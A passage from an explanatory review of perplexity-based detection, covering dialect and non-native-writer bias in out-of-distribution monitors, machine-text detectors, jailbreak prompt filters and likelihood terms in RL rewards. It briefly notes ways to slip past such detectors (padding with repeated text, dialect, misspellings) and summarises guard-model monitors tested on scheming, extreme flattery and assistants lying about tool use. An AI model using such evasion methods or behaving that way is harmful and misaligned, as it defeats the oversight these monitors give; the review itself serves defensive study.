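| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four types of Wikipedia subject | Ten other types | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity detected out-of-distribution inputs better in 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, and classifier confidence did better in both pairs with a semantic shift. A large background shift did not always make the classifier less accurate. A classifier trained on short film reviews was right 93.8% of the time on new film reviews and 94.4% of the time on business reviews, although perplexity flagged nearly all the business reviews as out-of-distribution.

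A dialect looks like an anomaly to a perplexity detector because perplexity combines differences in dialect with differences in meaning. For example, a customer whose card is often declined might write "My card be getting declined" in African American English (AAE) or "My card keeps getting declined" in Standard American English (SAE). The bank should treat both messages the same way, so the difference between them is background. Dialect should affect classifier confidence less than perplexity, provided the classifier has learned to ignore it.

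Arora and colleagues note that developers could use out-of-distribution detection to recognise text related to minority groups and adjust a model's behaviour, and that others could use it to discriminate against those groups. A support system that sends every high-perplexity message to a slower queue could discriminate without anyone intending it.

Perplexity also misses some real anomalies. When Arora and colleagues tested it on sentences with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, its AUROC was only 0.196, because repetition is easy to predict. An attacker could therefore lower the perplexity of a harmful message by padding it with repeated text. Random spelling errors in a single word gave an AUROC of 0.439, because such a small change barely affects the average.

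### A fine-tuned model and its parent

Large language models offer a convenient background model. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a particular use by fine-tuning it on examples, and they can compare the result with its pretrained parent. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested the ratio between the two:

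ratio = p_fine-tuned(x) / p_parent(x)

(They invert the ratio, which doesn't affect the ranking.) A text similar to the fine-tuning data should become much more probable after fine-tuning, while one on another subject should gain little or become less probable.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies using a likelihood ratio. If a developer knew the true distributions of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts, the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two would be the best possible test. Nobody knows the out-of-distribution texts in advance, so every method relies on an assumption about them. Using the raw likelihood assumes that out-of-distribution texts are random strings, all equally probable, while comparing it with the pretrained parent's likelihood assumes that they are ordinary language about other things, which is more realistic for most systems.

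Zhang and colleagues obtained these AUROCs with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| In-distribution text | Out-of-distribution text | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five types of request to a voice assistant | Two other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests an assistant can handle (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
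| Legitimate Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The figure of 0.008 is mainly due to length. Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole text, which falls with every added token, and newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences. Averaging over tokens would probably have corrected much of this, so the jump to 1.000 exaggerates the ratio's advantage over perplexity. The voice-assistant requests are probably a fairer comparison. On CLINC150, a method that also used the labels of the in-distribution requests scored 0.982, better than the ratio.

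The ratio did worse than raw likelihood at detecting spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words deliberately to evade filters, which violates the assumption that out-of-distribution texts are normal language. Misspellings are improbable under both models, so the ratio largely cancels the signal that raw likelihood relies on. Fine-tuning the background model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but this requires examples of the texts to be detected.

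The ratio also performed poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could tell mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions, using a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. On the questions alone, the AUROC was 0.13, far worse than guessing. When they calculated the ratio on the fine-tuned model's answers instead, the AUROC rose to 0.61. Calculating it on the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.75, but the same measure fell to 0.13 in a legal chatbot. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in all these comparisons.

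### A dialect query with and without the ratio

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on past customer messages, nearly all in SAE, and wants to flag messages that are not about banking. The numbers below are hypothetical, but the gap of 0.6 nats between the dialects is close to the 0.56 that Yang measured in reasoning questions. The last column is the fine-tuned model's mean surprisal minus the parent's, which equals the negative logarithm of the likelihood ratio per token. A higher number means a message looks more out-of-distribution.

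| Message | Fine-tuned model | Parent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, about a declined card | 2.4 | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| AAE, about a declined card | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| SAE, asking for a recipe | 3.3 | 3.2 | +0.1 |

If the bank flags every message with a mean surprisal above 2.9, it catches the recipe request but also flags the AAE message about a banking problem. No threshold on raw surprisal works much better, because the two messages are only 0.3 nats apart. If the bank subtracts the base model's surprisal from the fine-tuned model's and flags differences above −0.5, it flags the recipe request and passes both card messages. Fine-tuning made the card messages easier to predict in both dialects, and the dialect penalty cancelled because it was the same in both models.

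### When the two models do not share the gap

In general, the dialect penalty that remains after the correction is the gap under the fine-tuned model minus the gap under the background model. Keeping the fine-tuned model's gap at 0.6 nats, and changing only the background model, gives these differences for messages in AAE:

| Dialect gap in the background model | About a declined card | Asking for a recipe |
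|---|---|---|
| 0.6 nats | −1.0, passes | +0.1, flagged |
| None | −0.4, flagged | +0.7, flagged |
| 1.4 nats | −1.8, passes | −0.7, passes |

If the background model has no dialect gap, the whole penalty remains and the bank again flags the AAE customer. If its gap is larger than the fine-tuned model's, the bias reverses, so AAE messages look more typical of the bank's customers than equivalent SAE messages do, and the detector accepts the recipe request. An attacker might get a harmful message past such a detector by writing it in AAE.

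A pretrained parent probably has most of the same gap. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that even fine-tuning on AAE closed little of it, so ordinary fine-tuning may not change it much. But if the fine-tuning messages are almost all in SAE, the model may improve more on banking questions in SAE than in AAE, which would widen its gap and leave part of the penalty after the correction. If most customers write in AAE, the opposite could happen. None of these studies tested the ratio on matched dialect pairs, so its effect on real dialect users is unknown.

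Other background models seem less suitable for dialects. A general file compressor captures little English grammar, so it would probably compress the two card messages to similar lengths and cancel almost none of the gap. A model trained on text with randomly replaced words would learn word frequencies fairly well but word order badly, so it would probably leave most of the penalty for "card be getting" in place, as subtracting token priors does.

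Some evidence from machine-text detection suggests that a suitable background term helps informal writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that restoring such a term to a likelihood score largely removed the over-flagging of informal human text, but also weakened detection.

When text is rare under both models, the ratio cancels the effect of that rarity, whether it is harmless or suspicious. A bank that adopts the ratio to stop flagging AAE should therefore expect to miss some deliberately misspelled spam, and may need a separate check for it.

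### Perplexity in newer monitors

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, added a perplexity score to guard models, which are classifiers that decide whether a conversation is safe. They trained their own guard models on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that set, such as scheming and extreme flattery. They computed perplexity with a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. They set every threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data.

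With a 9-billion-parameter model, adding perplexity raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 38.8% to 43.1%. The largest gain, from 46.3% to 61.1%, was on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Adding perplexity didn't help with assistants that lied about using software tools, because those conversations had too few unusual tokens to change the average much. A dialect usually affects tokens throughout a message, so this kind of detector is more likely to flag a dialect than a brief lie.

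Feng and colleagues also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often harmless but unusual users would be flagged. The guard model flagged none of the conversations on its own and 10.9% with perplexity added, about eleven times the intended rate. The tokeniser may have lowered this figure, as it probably lowered the perplexity of the Khmer tweets.

A detector based on the model's internal activations did far worse. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the average of the training conversations, allowing for how much they normally vary. Combined with the guard model, it caught 44.8% of misbehaviour but flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. Replacing perplexity with another measure of unfamiliarity can make the problem worse. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used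 to fit the detector, it flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili conversations and still caught the same share of misbehaviour. A few dozen harmless AAE messages might help in the same way, but the result may not transfer, because Swahili is a separate language that is easy to recognise, while AAE overlaps heavily with SAE.

Perplexity also depends on how many acceptable outputs a task has. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared the perplexity of a model's own output with their own method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which uses the internal representations of individual tokens. In translation, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.72, close to their method's 0.77. In summarisation, it reached only 0.64 against 0.96, and it fell to 0.42 for one collection of news articles. They attribute the difference to the fact that a source sentence leaves a translator few choices, whereas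 an article has many good summaries. A summary can therefore have high perplexity even when the article is familiar.

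## Flagging machine-written and anomalous text

Detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity, while filters on chatbot prompts flag high perplexity because some attacks add strings of gibberish to a request. A school's detector may therefore flag a student's own writing because she uses everyday words, and a bank's filter may flag a customer's message as an attack because he writes "My card be getting declined."

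### Non-native writers of English

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

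The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, and Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to a limited range of vocabulary and grammar. Training frequency could well be part of the cause. Common words have high token priors, so an essay that uses mostly common words has low surprisal even if its argument is original. But a limited range also means repetition, and a model can predict a repeated word from its context even if the word is rare in the training data. The study measured perplexity but not word frequency, so it can't separate these two causes.

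An experiment on word choice gives better evidence than the comparison of groups. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding words, their perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the words in the American essays, their perplexity fell and the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The increase for the American essays is ambiguous, because ChatGPT had written part of the text and some of the flags were arguably correct. The decrease for the TOEFL essays is harder to dismiss, because the detectors flagged far fewer of them after they had become partly machine-written.

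The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and task. Eighth-graders probably make more spelling mistakes than people preparing for the TOEFL, which would raise their perplexity. To compare more similar writers, Liang and colleagues measured the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference whose review period ended before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the gap remained after controlling for reviewers' ratings (p = 0.033). This is fairly weak support, because a researcher's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

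### Non-native writers of Czech

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech. They used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to measure mean surprisal, which they call entropy. On Liang and colleagues' English essays they found the same pattern as before, with the TOEFL essays averaging 2.50 per token and the American ones 2.99. In Czech the order was reversed. Essays by 450 non-native students who had studied Czech for at least two years averaged 3.48, and 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren averaged 3.19.

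They argue that a limited vocabulary lowers surprisal in non-native writing, while errors raise it. In their account, the vocabulary effect is larger in English, but errors matter more in Czech because its more complex system of word endings gives learners more chances to make mistakes. Al Ali and colleagues confirmed that grammatical errors lowered the probability of the tokens in the affected words. They also found that essays by proficient non-native writers averaged only 2.97, as one would expect if errors were raising the figure. They did not test the explanation directly by correcting the errors and scoring the essays again.

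Al Ali and colleagues then ran three detectors on the Czech essays: a simple classifier based on word counts, a Czech language model that they fine-tuned as a detector, and a commercial product called Plagramme. These are the shares of human-written essays that each one flagged:

| Detector | Non-native | Native children | Proficient non-native | Native, aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
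| Fine-tuned model | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

No detector consistently flagged non-native writers more often than native writers. But the samples are small, with 29 essays in each of the last two groups and at most 100 per group for Plagramme, so the tests could have missed a moderate bias. The two detectors the team built also performed poorly. The word-count classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

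An earlier version of the fine-tuned model seemed biased, flagging 47.6% of the non-native essays and 28.4% of the native children's. The cause was the non-breaking space, an invisible formatting character that appeared only in the native children's files. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary space, the model flagged about 58% of the native essays. The figures in the table come from a version trained with random noise to make it less sensitive to such characters.

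In English, Plagramme still flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with surprisal (below 0.04, and in the unexpected direction). Low perplexity may explain many of the 2023 detectors' errors, but does not seem to explain those of this newer detector. The average correlation between surprisal and the detectors' scores was also weak across all the Czech texts, never stronger than 0.2.

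### How a single cutoff produces unequal error rates

Al Ali and colleagues report standard deviations as well as means, so it is possible to estimate what a detector using perplexity alone would do to each group. Assume that mean surprisal follows a normal distribution within each group. The American essays have a mean of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 0.44. To flag the lowest 5% of them, a school would set its cutoff 1.645 standard deviations below the mean:

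2.99 − 1.645 × 0.44 = 2.27

The TOEFL essays have a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The cutoff is only 0.6 standard deviations below their mean, so it flags 27% of them.

The table repeats the calculation for Czech and for a filter that flags the highest 5% of native essays instead of the lowest. It compares proficient non-native writers with native students aged 16 to 18.

| Writers | Low-perplexity cutoff | High-perplexity cutoff |
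|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 5% | 5% |
| Non-native, English | 27% | 0.1% |
| Non-native, Czech | 3% | 18% |
| Proficient non-native, Czech | 9% | 25% |

Flagging text with low perplexity mainly affects learners of English, while flagging text with high perplexity mainly affects learners of Czech. Proficient learners of Czech are flagged more often than native students under both rules, because their scores vary more (a standard deviation of 0.36 against 0.22). With 29 essays in each group, that difference in spread may be partly chance.

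The 27% estimate is less than half the 61% that Liang and colleagues measured, although their detectors also flagged about 5% of the native essays. The figures are not strictly comparable, since theirs is an average over seven detectors that had different cutoffs and mostly used the older GPT-2. But the gap suggests that the 2023 detectors relied on more than perplexity, and that some of those other features also made them more likely to flag the TOEFL essays.

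Genre can matter more than a writer's first language. Al Ali and colleagues trained their detectors on a corpus of Czech news, magazines and books, in which human texts averaged 3.30 and GPT-4o's imitations 2.14. A cutoff of 2.72, halfway between the two averages, would flag about 2% of the human texts in that corpus and miss about 2% of the generated ones. The same cutoff would flag 9% of the non-native essays and 17% of the native children's, but about 85% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, which averaged 2.34, and about 86% of human-written Wikipedia articles, which averaged 2.40.

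Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia and online news have low surprisal because the scoring model saw such text in training. Training frequency would then be affecting the scores of whole sources, although encyclopedia articles may also be predictable because they are formulaic. Detecting machine-written code raises a similar difficulty. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) tested perplexity on 500 human-written and 500 machine-written solutions in each of several programming languages. Perplexity separated the two well in C and C++ (AUROC 0.91), but the paper found it unsuitable for high-level languages and short snippets.

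### Dividing surprisal by the surprisal a model would expect

Some texts are hard to predict whether a person or a model writes them. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" seldom occur together, so a perplexity detector that hasn't seen the request finds the answer's perplexity high and classifies it as human writing. The paper's detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing the text's surprisal with the surprisal a similar model's choices would have at the same points.

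It uses two versions of one model, Falcon-7B: the base version, q, and the version tuned to follow instructions, p. For a text of N tokens, where wᵢ is the token that follows context cᵢ:

score = [ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | cᵢ) ] / [ −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | cᵢ) ln p(v | cᵢ) ]

The numerator is the text's mean surprisal under p. The denominator averages over every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by q's predictions, so it is the mean surprisal under p if each next token were sampled from q. If p and q were the same model, this would be the mean predictive entropy. The score is related to the likelihood ratio, but it divides average surprisals instead of probabilities. A score below 1 means the text has lower surprisal under p than tokens sampled from q would have on average. Hans and colleagues treat scores below 0.901 as machine-written.

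GPT-4's answer about the capybara had a mean surprisal of 2.20, above the averages for both human and machine text. The expected surprisal was about 3.0, so the score was 0.73, and Binoculars correctly classified the answer as machine-written.

The ratio cancels difficulty that comes from the context, but it doesn't fully cancel the effect of how rare or common a writer's words are. If someone always chooses the most common word that fits, the numerator falls below the denominator and the score drops. If someone writes in a dialect that the models predict poorly, the score should rise. On Yang's reasoning questions, African American English (AAE) added 0.56 nats of surprisal but only 0.29 of predictive entropy. For a text with 3.0 nats in both the numerator and the denominator, adding those amounts would raise the score from 1.00 to 1.08, further from the machine-written range. This estimate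 is rough because Yang used different models.

Famous texts show the effect of training frequency directly, since models have seen the same words in the same order many times. The US Constitution had a mean surprisal of 0.67 and a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range. It was one of three texts that Binoculars misclassified among the 11 well-known texts Hans and colleagues tried. The others were Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the television series *Cosmos*. In some cases, though, the correction removes most of the effect. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" had a surprisal of 1.12 and an unreleased Dylan song had 3.30, but their scores were 0.92 and 1.01, and Binoculars classified both as human.

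Binoculars improves on raw perplexity mainly when false positives must be very rare. On news articles, perplexity under Falcon had an AUROC of 0.99, but with the cutoff set for a false positive rate of 0.01%, it detected only 65% of ChatGPT's articles, while Binoculars detected 95%. On student essays, perplexity detected 78% and Binoculars 98%. The news collection had 2,500 human articles, so a rate of 0.01% there means no false positives at all, and the true rate could be somewhat higher.

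Hans and colleagues also tested essays from a website where non-native speakers practise academic English. Binoculars classified 99.67% of them correctly both before and after grammar correction, which shows that errors make little difference. Grammar correction changes little of a writer's vocabulary, so the comparison does not test the effect of simple words, but the low error rate suggests that they did little harm either. In languages that are scarce in web data, Binoculars seldom flagged human text but missed much of the machine text.

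### Manuscripts before and after editing

Professional editing changes a text's wording but not its author or content, so the versions before and after editing are close to a matched pair. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on both versions of 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays. They compared each document as the client submitted it with the version a native-speaking editor returned. The documents came from Wordvice, an English-editing company that employs Jeong and has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited writing.

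About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so practically every flag on them is a false positive. These are the results for six of the detectors on that period:

| Detector | Basis of its score | Flagged before editing | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Mean surprisal | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood relative to alternative wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Local changes in token probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
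| Binoculars | Ratio between two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Classifier trained on GPT-2's output | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE | Classifier trained on many models' output | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The 99.8% figure is mostly due to the cutoff. Park and colleagues used the detectors off the shelf, converted each raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this meant flagging any text with a mean surprisal below 5 nats, or a perplexity below 148. Ordinary prose is nearly always below that. The manuscripts' mean surprisal, calculated back from their average scores, was roughly 3.0, about the same as that of the American school essays under Llama. A cutoff of 5 would flag almost all of those essays too, so the result isn't evidence that log-likelihood flags non-native writers more often than native ones. The study also has no manuscripts by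 native writers for comparison.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the cutoffs and consider the changes after editing more reliable. But the change in the share flagged also depends on the cutoff, although they say it does not. The share changes only if some documents lie near the cutoff, and for log-likelihood almost none did. The change in the underlying score is better evidence. It corresponds to a fall of about 0.1 nats in mean surprisal, and more heavily edited documents tended to change more (a rank correlation of 0.29).

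Editing therefore made these texts look slightly more machine-written by raw likelihood, whereas more native-sounding vocabulary made the TOEFL essays look more human. The two results are compatible if, as the Czech study proposes, errors raise surprisal and limited vocabulary lowers it. Editors correct errors and odd phrasing, which makes a text easier to predict. They seem to have barely changed the level of vocabulary, since average word length rose only from 5.20 to 5.25 letters. Not all the trained classifiers followed this pattern, and MAGE's false positives fell by more than half.

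The 0.0% false positive rate for Binoculars needs checking. Park and colleagues describe its raw score only as a "CE ratio" and flag ratios above 1, but in Hans and colleagues' original version, low ratios indicate machine text. If Park and colleagues used the original score, they flagged the wrong end of the scale. The manuscripts' average would then be about 0.91, close to the proper cutoff of 0.901, and a correct test might have flagged nearly half of them. If they used the inverse, the average manuscript would score about 1.1 on the original scale, and a false positive rate near zero is plausible. Hans and colleagues' result on non-native essays makes the inverse more likely, but it is unclear from Park and colleagues' paper which score they used.

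Some of the other rates are also unstable. For the same period, another set of results in the same paper has MAGE at 21.9% before editing instead of 16.7%, and a third classifier, RADAR, at 75.8% instead of 88.3%.

### Autistic writers and a gap that perplexity does not explain

A detector can treat two groups differently even if their writing is equally predictable. Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations of using AI, and some suspect that detectors mistake a formal or repetitive style for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this by running OpenAI's 2019 classifier for GPT-2 output on 59,947 Reddit posts. Some posts came from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

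The classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism forum posts were shorter on average, and the classifier was more likely to flag short posts. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, cutting each to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjustment for perplexity, sentence length and other features, posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being classified as machine-written.

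Perplexity was about equal in the two groups, and slightly higher in the autism forums, so the low-perplexity rule cannot explain the gap. In the test with equal lengths, perplexity had no significant effect on the classifier's scores. The classifier was probably not responding to how common the words were in training.

The gap is small and comes from one old classifier. The groups are approximate, because anyone can post in either kind of forum. Chambers and Kelley reasonably argue that this mixing hides part of the true difference, but differences in topic between the forums could also have created some of the measured gap.

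OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged under 2% of these posts overall, which is surprisingly low given that it flagged 93% of the manuscripts in the editing study. The gap may be due to genre or to differences in how the two teams ran the classifier. Either way, a false positive rate measured on one kind of writing is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Perplexity also does not predict who reports being accused. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. A detector that flags low perplexity should be less likely to flag AAE than Standard American English (SAE). But Black students do not necessarily write school assignments in AAE, and teachers also accuse students without using a detector.

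### Prompt filters that flag high perplexity

Some attacks on chatbots use a program to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The string often looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is very high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two filters against these attacks. One measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other divides the prompt into windows of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high. The thresholds were set just high enough to let through every prompt in a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English.

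Both filters caught every prompt the search program produced. To measure how often ordinary users' prompts would be flagged by mistake, the researchers applied the filters to AlpacaEval, a collection of harmless instructions for testing chatbots. Filtering flagged about one in ten of these prompts, on average over the models they tried.

A false-positive rate of 10% is high for a service with many users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that catches all 100 and flags a tenth of the rest raises about 100,000 alarms, of which about one in a thousand is correct. How much harm the false alarms do depends on what happens to the flagged prompts. A second check by another model would take little compute, but an automatic refusal would turn away a tenth of the harmless requests.

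The way the thresholds were chosen may explain the high rate. They were set by the most surprising text in a collection of short, plain English requests, which is less varied than what people send to chatbots, so real messages can easily exceed them. Every request in the collection was also harmful, and none was flagged. The filters detect strange text, so a harmless user who writes strangely is more likely to trigger them than someone who asks for something dangerous in standard English.

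Using windows makes a filter more sensitive to a short stretch of gibberish, but it also gives each harmless prompt more chances to be flagged. If 1% of harmless windows exceed the threshold, and the windows are independent, a 200-token prompt with 20 windows has an 18% chance of a false alarm. One unusual name, web address or line of code may be enough to trigger one. Prompts written in a dialect could be at particular risk, because the filter scores a prompt by its most surprising window and a dialect raises surprisal in many of them.

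Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns that prompts with code, web addresses or mathematics have naturally high perplexity and could cause many false positives, and that a single threshold may not suit every topic. It gives no measured false-positive rate, but Kotti and colleagues' results suggest that the rate for code would vary by programming language. The paper also reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against one attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text.

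In Feng and colleagues' test in Swahili, adding perplexity to a guard model raised its false positive rate from zero to 10.9%. That system combined perplexity with a classifier, so a filter based on perplexity alone could do better or worse. Such a filter might flag almost nothing in a language like Khmer, which had very low perplexity per token in Yang's tests.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that detects encoded text, such as a message in cipher, by its average number of characters per token. It needs no language model. Tokenisers keep only frequent strings whole, so unfamiliar text breaks into many short tokens, and the average is almost purely a measure of training frequency. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in cipher (2.1 characters per token).

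The best cutoff for each of four tokenisers correctly classified at least 99.7% of about 20,000 English prompts and their encoded copies. The two researchers, who work for the software company JFrog, chose the cutoffs on the same prompts, which slightly inflates the accuracy. Perplexity alone separated the English and encoded prompts much less clearly.

Outside English, the method has the same problem as perplexity. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter became much worse at telling them from encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by using a second tokeniser to recognise such scripts and handle them separately. A dialect of English should cause less trouble. AAE tweets took only slightly more tokens than their SAE versions, so a cutoff low enough to pass ordinary English should pass most AAE as well, though nobody has tested this on real prompts.

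## Likelihood inside reward signals

Developers also use likelihood to shape what a model writes. After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward can use likelihood to penalize drift from an earlier version of the model, to measure how well the model's reasoning leads to a known answer, or to favor likely text. Many developers also use reward models, which learn to imitate people's preferences. Reward models don't compute likelihood, but they may still learn to score common language higher.

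### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Training on reward alone can ruin a model's writing. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalise the trained model for moving away from it. Write π(y) for the trained model's probability of a response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and R(y) for the reward. Training maximises the average of R(y) minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the trained model's responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) expands the logarithm, which turns the objective into the average of:

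R(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β ln π(y)

The middle term is a likelihood score. It gives every response β times its log-likelihood under the reference model, regardless of quality. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

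R(y) − β ( ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives:

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + constant

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( R(y)/β )

The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it matches the Boltzmann distribution in physics, and that control theorists had derived it by 2007. For two responses a and b, it implies:

π(a) / π(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × exp( [R(a) − R(b)] / β )

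Suppose answers A and B earn the same reward, but the reference model assigns A 20 times the probability of B because A uses more common words. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β also produces A 20 times as often. B would need β ln 20 more reward to become equally likely. When β is 0.1, that is 0.30, which is a lot if rewards run from 0 to 1. Some developers use a much weaker penalty, and at β = 0.001 the extra reward needed is only 0.003.

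The penalty applies to the whole response, so a dialect's disadvantage grows with length. Take a 50-token reply in Standard American English (SAE) and an equally good version in African American English (AAE) with 0.56 nats more surprisal per token, the gap that Yang measured on reasoning questions. The reference model favours the SAE reply by 28 nats, so the AAE reply needs 2.8 more reward at β = 0.1, or 0.028 at β = 0.001. (This compares two particular replies. How often the model answers in AAE at all also depends on how many AAE replies are possible.)

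In this ideal solution, the penalty leaves the reference model's preference for common wording unchanged, but real training can strengthen it. Suppose a model gives a common correct wording a probability of 0.20, a rare correct wording 0.01 and wrong answers 0.79, and only correct answers earn a reward. In the simplest kind of training, each answer has its own adjustable score, which changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Both correct wordings earn the same reward, but the common one's score rises 20 times as fast because the model writes it 20 times as often, so the ratio of their probabilities grows beyond 20.

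*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates this pressure toward a few outputs, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty will often fail to overcome it, because a model can easily learn to repeat one correct response but may be unable to represent the ideal distribution over all of them. A stronger penalty would then prevent rare wordings from disappearing, but would also keep them rare.

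*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. The model should then produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, so two equally good answers would become equally common even if one was more common at the start. Adding the KL penalty would pull both answers back toward their frequencies under the reference model.

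### The probability of a reference answer as a reward

In mathematics, a program can often check a model's final answer against a known one. In other subjects, a correct answer can take many forms, and simple checkers reject too many of them. Several methods use no checker and rely instead on the idea that good reasoning should make the right answer likely. The model writes its reasoning, the training program replaces the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that reference answer.

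Write p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, each given the question, the reasoning and the earlier tokens. The main designs combine them differently:

- VeriFree: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- RLPR: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, minus a baseline
- Log-probability: ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

VeriFree, introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses the product of the reference answer's token probabilities as a reward. This product is the chance that the model would write exactly the reference answer, so it equals the expected reward when an exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that one unlikely token, such as an unexpected synonym, can dominate the product. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only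 from 0.54 to 0.55.

Rare wording in a reference answer affects what a model learns from a question much more under VeriFree than under the other two designs. Suppose the answer has two tokens, one for a choice of wording and one for the substance. The substance token has a probability of 0.8 after good reasoning and 0.2 after poor reasoning. The table shows how much more reward good reasoning earns than poor reasoning when the wording token has a probability of 0.5 or 0.01.

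| Reward | Common wording (0.5) | Rare wording (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | 0.30 | 0.006 |
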